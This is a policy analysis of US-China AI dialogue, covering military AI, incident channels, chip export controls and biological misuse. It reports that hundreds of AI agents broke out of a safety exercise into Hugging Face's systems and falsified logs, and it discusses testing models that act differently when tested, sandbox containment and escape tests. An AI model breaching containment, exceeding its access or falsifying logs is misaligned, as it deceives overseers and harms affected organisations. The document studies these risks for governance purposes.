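Checking compliance is even harder. Kissinger and Allison pointed out that nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, while AI deployment is difficult to observe. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for permission to fire. The difference is in the software, which satellites cannot photograph and an army could change the day after an inspector left. Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, but they would also show an opponent how an army picks its targets and how fast it works.

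Kissinger himself had doubted in 2019 that governments would share this kind of information. With AI, he said, "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons" (MIT Technology Review, *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger*, 2019). *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines the features that make AI hard to control and proposes steps governments could take now to improve the chances of later agreements. Until someone finds a way to inspect software without exposing military secrets, a rule on military AI will work mainly where each side would want to follow it anyway.

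### Nuclear command, decision support and autonomous weapons

How far each side would want to follow a rule that keeps a person in charge depends on what the AI is doing. The two countries' interests are closest in nuclear command, which means the people, procedures and communications through which a government orders the use of nuclear weapons. A government whose own machine launched a missile by mistake would face retaliation, so it has good reason to keep a person in charge whatever its rival does. A promise to do so can therefore be useful without inspection.

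Even so, their interests do not match completely. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack could be tempted by a system that retaliates without them. The Lima principle also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could comply with it by making that decision personally and still be acting on a false warning from an AI system.

The United States had proposed human control over nuclear launches before Lima. In February 2023, Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, included it among 12 non-binding norms for military AI that she presented in The Hague, according to WWSG's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, a repost of a Financial Times article. The revised declaration later that year omitted it, but the United States and China agreed to it in Lima.

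Decision-support software sorts intelligence or suggests targets and plans to a commander, who then decides. The chatbot in the merchant ship case did this kind of work. Both countries would lose if an error like the chatbot's led to a clash, but each also wants its commanders to decide faster than the other's. Requiring human control adds little, since a human already makes the decision. Governments could do more good by agreeing to contact the other side before acting on certain kinds of warning, or by requiring their own staff to label intelligence that AI helped to produce, which either country could do without waiting for the other.

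The two countries' interests clash most over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further approval. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that needs approval to strike becomes useless, while one that doesn't can go on fighting. A side that kept a promise of human approval could therefore lose to a side that broke it. The stakes are high, since drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap autonomous systems alongside expensive weapons, and requiring approval for every strike would defeat much of that plan.

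In September 2026, Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, also described the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Li wrote that neither country will slow down alone because each fears losing the initiative in fields that include military AI.

The advice to start with military AI is ambiguous because it covers both nuclear command, which is nearly a shared-risk topic, and autonomous weapons, which are about as contested as chip controls.

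### Whether the topic is too contested to come first

Opponents of starting with military AI doubt that restraint is possible at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that Washington can only try to deter China and cannot decide for it whether there will be a "decent peace", a phrase from the Pentagon's latest defence strategy. Long Walls' *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, a summary of related work by a co-author of Dodge, points out that governments are pouring money into AI because it could greatly increase their power. Trump has his own reason for caution. In September he told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News). If he feels that way about AI in general, he is unlikely to let the PLA learn how American drones choose their targets.

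The record only partly supports this objection. Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear principle after one round of AI talks, four months after China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms. The Shenzhen understanding, whatever it contains, came before any confirmed round of the new dialogue.

But these principles require very little of either government. Sullivan said that nobody was about to do what the Lima statement rules out, and Trump said that he and Xi had left their limits undefined. Two years after Lima, neither government has reported a rule that puts the principle into practice. The change of administration in Washington and the choice of trade officials to run the talks may each explain part of the delay, or perhaps neither government wanted more than a general statement. The evidence does not show which of these explanations is right.

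Defence officials could find out by meeting to write down what the Lima principle rules out, for example whether an AI system may recommend a nuclear launch or only pass on the warning that leads to one. This would be a fairly small task, requiring no inspection and no limit on drones. If they succeeded, Liao's crisis scenarios would be a sensible second task, and autonomous weapons could wait. If they could not agree on the meaning of a sentence their presidents had already approved, they would not be able to agree on a rule for Hegseth's drones.

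## The case for starting with incident channels and technical exchange

Washington and Beijing could warn each other about a runaway AI agent without first agreeing on what human control means or which AI risk is worst. Some analysts would therefore begin with regular exchanges, such as passing on warnings or comparing ways of testing models.

An emergency channel for AI could suit Chinese officials, who have been wary of limits. Jake Sullivan said that they naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about such a channel when they met the Americans in California in 2023. A channel would not restrict any capability, so it should arouse less suspicion than a rule about drones or chips.

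The Geneva talks of 2024 went badly partly because the two sides came to discuss different things. The United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, according to Singer's Carnegie Endowment article. The Chinese delegates dismissed the worry about runaway AI as almost theoretical, the Los Angeles Times reported. Agreeing beforehand on who attends and what each side brings might have prevented some of this, though China would still have been just as interested in chips.

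### A modest first stage

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a discussion on 6 October 2026 about a workable first stage for the talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The governments would start by sharing limited information about a few worrying incidents, including some that are already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. Public cases are a sensible start because nobody has to declassify anything. Officials would also learn how the other side describes incidents before either side has one it would prefer to keep quiet.

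Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment put more weight on technical exchange. He wants specialists to compare how they assess loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable and independent for people to oversee and correct. They could also compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test, and of building sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a model.

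Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action. Each side describes its methods and then decides for itself what to do, without making its own testing or restraint depend on the other's. The two sides don't have to bargain, but they have no agreement to enforce. If Chinese developers learned of a better sandbox and ignored it, Washington would have no grounds for complaint. That is tolerable for testing methods, because a country that tests its models better is safer whatever its rival does. Parallel action would not work for a limit that disadvantages whichever country observes it.

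James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at Brookings that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. The two countries see the risks differently, he said, and negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. According to China Daily, Chan had similarly modest hopes for the November round: a regular, structured dialogue and some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. That round was still unconfirmed in early December, so even this first stage may be running late.

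Two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy want something more permanent. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
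4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Godek and Elmgren model it on a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. They believe such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit from attending.

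Defining an AI incident is more than a procedural task, because officials must agree to some extent on which dangers matter. They could also quarrel over who writes the definition. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favours exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and red teams, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. The two governments could postpone this dispute by agreeing on three or four example incidents first and writing the general definition later.

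The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, emphasises regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before a crisis. Steve Kelly had tried to build such contact in April, when he went to Shanghai and Beijing with two other American specialists to discuss loss of control of AI systems. He presented a method that draws on intelligence work to spot early signs that a system is slipping out of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recall in *Ahead of Beijing* that some of their most substantive conversations took place in hallways, over meals and in private meetings.

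Unofficial contact of this kind can continue when relations are bad. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the institution's Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Officials have a harder job because they must speak for their governments during a crisis.

### How a warning would travel

After the May summit, Elmgren and Koh worked out a provisional design for an incident channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Neither government has published a design. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

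The two countries would first need to agree on what triggers a notice. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which a system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

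This threshold could be too high. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten incidents, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm, to test eight criteria for raising an alarm. They found that certain ways of writing such rules cause people to miss incidents systematically. The post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* explains that their framework rates harm on a five-level scale, but that a low-scoring event can still justify an alert if other countries must help to contain it, or if it was a near miss that exposed a weakness developers elsewhere may share.

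Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department send the notice, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests American companies' models before release. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Pairing diplomats with technical staff makes sense because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both countries who know most about testing models often lack authority, while the offices with authority lack specialists. Bessent and He's trade teams would have to let warnings reach the specialists directly.

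A government can share only what it knows, and much of that comes from companies. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh would start now and improve domestic reporting along the way, since it may take too long to mature. Their order seems better for a voluntary channel, but until companies must report, Beijing could not tell whether Washington's silence meant that nothing had happened, that Washington did not know, or that it was hiding something.

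The notice should be short and technical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has presented a draft international standard, *ISO/IEC 25870*, that lists the minimum data an AI incident report needs, and the two governments could borrow from it. A first message might cover what the system did and when, which networks it may have reached, whether it is still running and what the other side should check. It should separate confirmed facts from guesses. Elmgren and Koh would leave out blame and intelligence.

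The existing lines are slow. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, needs 48 hours' notice. An AI channel would need one deadline for confirming receipt of a message and another for answering it. A duty officer can confirm receipt within minutes, but a proper answer may take days because engineers have to read through logs. If nobody confirms receipt, the sender will not know whether the other side is investigating or ignoring the message. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that word of an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

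Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The sender could leave out the model's design and the flaw an agent exploited, at least until the flaw is fixed. But each government has to assume that the other's intelligence services will read every notice, so the channel can carry only facts that the sender is willing to let them see.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

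The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows roughly what a warning could contain. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

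No AI channel existed then, so the notices below are hypothetical. They also assume that OpenAI immediately told the US government what it knew.

| Date | State of knowledge | What Washington could have told Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | A break-in, with OpenAI's role still unknown | Someone has broken into a site that hosts AI models. We don't know who. Check your accounts and files there. |
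| 20 July | OpenAI suspects its own agents and moves to contain them | The attackers were probably AI agents from an American company's test. No government ordered this. Tell us if you see similar activity. |
| Late August | OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have published reports | Here are the reports. Our specialists can answer questions about how the agents got out. |

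The second notice would have been more valuable than the first, which would have added little to what Hugging Face had announced. If the agents had also entered a Chinese network, Chinese officials might have mistaken the traces for an American government operation, and a prompt explanation could have stopped them from retaliating. Chinese companies could have looked for signs of intrusion sooner. Washington would also have had a precedent to cite the next time a Chinese system misbehaved.

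In return, Washington would have admitted that an American company had lost control of its agents and revealed that hundreds of them could carry out a break-in together. The second disclosure would have interested a rival's armed forces. But OpenAI and METR published their findings on 26 August, so an early warning would have given Beijing most of this information no more than about five weeks sooner.

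Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, Washington might not have sent a notice, because the break-in does not seem to have endangered lives or required a large-scale response. Gomez and colleagues' near-miss criterion would probably have covered the break-in, since other developers test similar agents in similar sandboxes.

Beijing would also have had only Washington's word that this was an accident. A government that had used AI agents to attack a foreign company might send the same message. The reports published later gave outsiders something to check, and Washington would want similar reports if a Chinese company's agents broke into an American bank. The two governments can share such reports through the channel, but someone independent has to write them.

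### What specialists can safely compare

Specialists who compare methods might spread dangerous knowledge or accidentally reveal how capable their own country's systems are, as Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams warn in IAPS's 2024 guide to Track II dialogues. Official talks would run the same risks.

Guest and Williams distinguish between tests for a model's offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build biological weapons, and tests for evasive ones, such as copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. Testers often use careful prompts or extra training to draw out an ability, so explaining a good test for weapons knowledge can also show how to extract that knowledge from a model. It is harder to see how a rival could weaponize a model's skill at escaping its own overseers, so tests of evasion are safer to discuss.

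The guide's distinctions suggest an agenda along these lines:

| Subject | Safer to discuss | Better to withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a model can escape oversight | How to design the test, including how to simulate risky actions | Findings that reveal what an unreleased model can do |
| Whether a model can help make weapons | How much access auditors need and how to keep them independent | Prompts and training methods that bring the ability out |
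| Ways of making models safer | How to detect unusual behaviour; how to keep several AI systems safe when they interact | Techniques that also make models more useful, such as better training on human feedback |
| Keeping dangerous models from third parties | What researchers should and should not publish | How a company protects its models' parameters |

Even the choice of subject can reveal something about what a country's models can do. If the Americans kept raising AI-designed pathogens, Chinese specialists might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models had become better at designing them. Sharing methods for blocking harmful requests might also help China censor political questions, because it requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas could be adapted to block political ones.

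Officials may not notice when a technical detail is valuable, so Singer wants the American government to work with the companies that build the models to prepare for the talks, while bearing in mind that those companies have their own interests. Bessent wants an exchange of testing practices that would cover models "before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The testing methods could be suitable to share, but the results would often be the kind of information that Guest and Williams would keep out of the talks.

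Starting with technical exchange therefore suits loss of control much better than biological misuse. Loss of control would have been a poor choice of topic in Geneva, given how the Chinese delegates reacted, but Beijing now seems more receptive. Xi has recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as Elmgren and Koh point out.

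### Whether anyone would answer

An incident channel helps only if both sides answer it, and the two countries' existing lines have a poor record. Beijing did not answer American calls after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Kimmel mentions another call, which the PLA did not connect, and fears the same would happen in a politically sensitive AI incident. On this view, the governments should first agree on something worth talking about, because angry officials won't use a line just because it exists.

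Elmgren and Koh designed their channel with this history in mind. They would put it in civilian agencies because disputes often disrupt military contacts first. Routine exchanges would keep it in use between emergencies, and formal recognition by both governments would make it harder to drop. They also expect that if both governments fear AI accidents equally, neither will have much reason to make the channel conditional on other demands.

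Their answer is convincing for accidents that plainly embarrass only the company responsible, but less convincing when an accident looks like an attack. For a week after the Hugging Face break-in began, OpenAI had not identified its own agents as the likely attackers. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing would first have asked whether the American government was behind the break-in, and a channel that avoids attribution is badly suited to answering that question. Civilian control would not help either if a tariff dispute stopped the trade teams from talking.

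The objection is partly right, because Elmgren and Koh's channel does need agreed content, including a common template and a shared idea of what counts as an incident. But this is much less than a deal on pathogens or drones would require, and the two governments could test with little effort whether it is enough. Each month they could exchange a practice notice and a report on one already public incident, and record how long each reply takes. If the trade truce lapsed in January and the replies stopped, both would know not to rely on the channel in an emergency.

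## The case for dealing with chip controls at the same time, and the doubts about any talks

Chinese diplomats used the only round of AI talks under Biden to protest American restrictions on technology. Some people conclude that chip controls should be on the agenda from the start, because Beijing will raise them anyway and the two governments might at least bargain over them. Others doubt that Washington gains much from talking to Beijing about AI, whatever the agenda.

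### Geneva, May 2024

The two delegations met on 14 May 2024. The White House published its account as the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
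| Others present | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department | Officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Views on governing AI | Systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, with a global consensus on that basis | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, with the United Nations in the leading role |
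| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, which fits Singer's description of a team of foreign policy experts, but China's technology regulators also attended. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which issues the chip controls. Both governments had therefore sent people who could have discussed the restrictions in some detail if they had prepared to do so.

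Both sides brought complaints to the meeting on AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Watson did not explain what kind of Chinese misuse the Americans had in mind. The obvious targets of the Chinese complaint were the Commerce Department's controls on advanced chips and an order Biden had signed nine months earlier to restrict American investment in China's AI industry. Since both measures were about AI, it would have been odd for Chinese diplomats not to mention them.

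It's harder to say how much of the meeting the restrictions took up. The Chinese foreign ministry gave them one sentence, after a longer passage on principles and the United Nations. Six months later, the Tsinghua researchers Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu wrote in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024) that dialogue between the governments "tends to stall" at restrictions and sanctions. They did not say whether they had heard this from people who were in Geneva.

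No second round followed under Biden, and neither government seems to have explained why. Sun and Zhang come closest to an explanation with their view that American technology policy had made China much less willing to cooperate on AI. Other possible reasons are that the delegations left Geneva without an agreement to carry out and that the American presidential election was less than six months away.

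The Lima statement complicates the Chinese explanation. Six months after Geneva, with the American restrictions still in place, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The restrictions may have stopped officials from meeting again, but they did not prevent an agreement that required little of either president.

### The argument for linkage

Sun and Zhang called it contradictory for Washington to seek a dialogue with China while suppressing its technology. After the Geneva talks, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for hindering cooperation. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said much the same about climate talks in 2021. On this view, American officials are asking China for a favour when they seek its help in making AI safe,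 while also trying to hold back its AI companies.

China restricts technology too. In the months before the May summit, it blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, as TAG24 reported. A pathogen would kill Chinese people whatever chips their companies could buy, so China would also harm itself by refusing to cooperate because of chip controls. But Chinese officials can still tie the talks to chip controls without walking out, by attending, complaining and agreeing to very little.

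The practical argument for putting chip controls on the agenda is that a planned dispute over them would do less harm than an unplanned one. If they have their own session, with people present who can change the rules, the dispute might stay out of the session on pathogens. The two governments could also negotiate chip controls and pathogens together as a package deal.

Bargaining over export controls is plausible because the two countries have already done it. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered a month later with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments shelved their measures under the trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This swap of trade restrictions shows that Washington will sometimes give up a control in return for a concession, but no one has yet made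 such an exchange for a concession on AI safety.

A deal of that kind might let Chinese companies rent more American computing power if Beijing required its developers to test models for biological risk before publishing them. Renting would suit such a deal better than chip sales, because Washington could cut off access if Beijing broke the agreement but could not recall chips already in a Chinese data centre.

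There are two reasons to doubt that this would work. If governments can trade restrictions for concessions, each has a reason to impose new ones. Beijing may also want American chips less than supporters of linkage assume. Bessent said in November, according to The Straits Times, that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, permission to buy H200s would be a weak offer.

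Trump may also be unable to deliver what he offers. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, which Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA left Trump less room to keep his promises. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A Chinese negotiator who agreed to safety tests in exchange for chips would have to worry that Congress might block the sales.

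### Keeping chips in separate meetings

Sun's May 2026 suggestion to discuss chips in separate meetings is a smaller change from his 2024 position than it seems. In 2024, he and Zhang already wanted officials to hold preliminary meetings, agree on a clearer agenda and turn from bilateral quarrels to common problems. Sun, a Chinese scholar, shares Beijing's complaint about American restrictions but does not want the AI talks to settle it.

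American officials followed a similar approach in September, when they left chip controls out of their proposal for incident alerts. If both governments keep the issues separate, they can disagree about chips and still compare testing methods.

RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, argued in a commentary a week after the Geneva talks that governments cannot fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relationship, so they have to manage whatever might derail the talks. Separate meetings can keep chips off the agenda, but negotiators will still remember what happened the week before.

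### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American chips, but they could rent them. A company in Shanghai could pay a data centre in Malaysia to train a model on Nvidia hardware without the chips ever entering China. The US Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. A company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across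 linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres, and operators that now serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, because the department thinks traders in those countries are more likely to pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

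The rule reversed earlier American policy. The department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the supplier ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The change came shortly after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

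The most awkward detail for the AI talks is who wrote the rule. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers took this unusual wording as a sign that the American government was split over whether to issue the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI dialogue, so Chinese negotiators face an official who wants to discuss shared risks but is also responsible for the restriction.

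Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry's spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation. Bloomberg's reporters expected the dispute to affect the coming AI dialogue, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

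The rule seemed to change very little at first. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, CNA reported, although ABC News had said it applied immediately. China's readout of the meeting did not mention chips. It promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times, and Xi said the two countries should manage constructively any differences they could not yet resolve. By Bessent's account, Xi also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. If Beijing had insisted on linking AI talks to chip controls, it would probably have withheld at least some of this.

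The November round of working-level talks was still unconfirmed in early December. Guo told CNA that the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. In her view, this was because Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk to, not because it was angry.

If the round did not take place, the reason may have been the rule, the split in the American cabinet, or a simple delay. The presidents' warm words are weak evidence that separating the talks from chip controls works, because such words are easy to say. Better evidence would be Chinese specialists arriving to compare testing methods while the rule was still in force.

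The timetable leaves some room for a bargain. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, nine days after the trade truce runs out, so Chinese negotiators who want the rule softened have a reason to raise it in the same weeks as any AI talks and with the same American officials.

### Doubts about talking at all

Few who doubt the value of talks want to cancel them. McGuire expects little more from them, Blumenthal fears theft of intellectual property, and Dodge and Hochberg would rely on deterrence. One of the main arguments against relying on the dialogue comes from Bessent, who leads it.

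Their first worry is what Beijing wants. Just before the Geneva talks, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China believes it can gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, and hopes to look like a responsible power. Zhao was not arguing against the talks, but a sceptic could conclude from his account that Chinese officials would come to learn what worries American specialists, ask for looser chip controls and give little back. What happened in Geneva fits that conclusion fairly well.

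Promises would also be hard to verify. Suppose Beijing agreed that Chinese companies would test new models for biological risk. A company could skip the test or hide a bad result, and no American official would know. This objection is strongest for models that a company doesn't release. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which American specialists can download and test to see whether they help with making a pathogen. The specialists would find out only after publication, which is late, but they would at least know whether the promise was reliable.

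Sceptics can point out that the November rule lets Washington learn about some Chinese use of American chips without relying on Beijing's promises. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China must now identify their end users, according to ABC News. But the rule covers only American hardware abroad, so Washington will see less if the rule pushes Chinese companies to train on Chinese chips at home.

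Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC in November (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). This reasoning is sensible for cyberattacks, because a laboratory with a stronger model can find and fix software weaknesses before someone with a weaker model exploits them.

Bessent overstated the case, though, when he said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A lead does not protect the United States from accidents at American companies, and it makes them more likely if staying ahead means rushing tests. A lead also helps less against biological attacks, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, which may be far from the best one, and people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

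### The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models

Americans also accuse Chinese companies of copying their models, usually through distillation. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The developer does not need to steal the original's parameters, and its model can gain much of the original's ability at a small part of the cost. In the spring of 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, TAG24 reported. The accusation was broad enough to cover much more than distillation.

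If the accusation is true, the United States gets less protection from its lead, because a rival can copy American models within months. Chip controls also achieve less, since copying reduces the computing power a developer needs. The copied model may lack the original's safeguards, because a developer can train on the useful answers and leave out the refusals.

For a sceptic, this is a good reason not to compare methods with the other side. But distillation depends on access to a model's answers, which companies sell to customers every day, and cancelling the talks would not cut off that access. The more realistic danger, which Singer and the IAPS guide describe, is that a specialist gives away a good prompt or a training method. Washington can reduce that danger by deciding beforehand what its delegates may say.

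The accusation could still cause trouble in the dialogue. When American officials complained in Geneva of Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials responded by complaining about chip controls. They would probably do so again if the Americans raised the accusation, and Washington could hardly ask Beijing to leave its grievances for another meeting while raising its own.

### Whether talking costs anything

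Supporters reply to the sceptics that talks do not require concessions. In Geneva the Americans listened to the Chinese complaint and changed nothing. In November Bessent told his New York audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later Washington tightened the chip rules, and the presidents still met as planned.

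This reply is right about formal concessions, but a government can also make concessions informally by holding back restrictions, without the other side having to offer anything in return. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. American media also reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there", CNA reported.

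The United States seems to have held back on chip controls to protect the summit and the trade truce. The AI dialogue was a small part of both, so sceptics are mostly wrong to blame it. But as long as the trade teams run the dialogue, American officials will have trouble showing that they delayed a chip rule to protect soybean sales and not the AI talks. They could more easily show that the AI talks aren't holding up chip controls by issuing the next rule when it is ready, even if that is in the week of the Miami summit.

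## Whether biological and cyber misuse are shared risks

Biological and cyber misuse are at the top of most lists of first topics for the AI talks. How far each is a shared risk depends partly on whether both governments fear it, whether either gains from it, whether they can act against it without revealing secrets, and whether each can tell if the other is acting. By these criteria, biological misuse by terrorists is more of a shared risk than cyber misuse, mainly because both governments hack for their own purposes and neither would gain from an epidemic.

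### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

The worry about biology is that AI could give people uplift, meaning more ability to cause biological harm than they would get from other sources such as the internet. The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for stages of building a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

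The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

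These results are mildly reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but they are weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real project would have been harder, because the participants had an equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately. But people with more practice at questioning AI might have benefited more from it.

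Developers' later assessments are more worrying. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, which tested beginners rather than well-funded groups. But a developer's judgement of its own model is harder for outsiders to check than a trial with a published method, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models.

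The United States and China could reasonably agree on precautions that impose little burden without settling how large the danger is, because an epidemic would do so much harm. The same evidence is a weaker argument for a more burdensome measure, such as a ban on publishing powerful models.

### Whether Beijing shares the worry

Chinese documents describe the danger in terms American officials would recognise. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that AI could help extremists and terrorists obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks.

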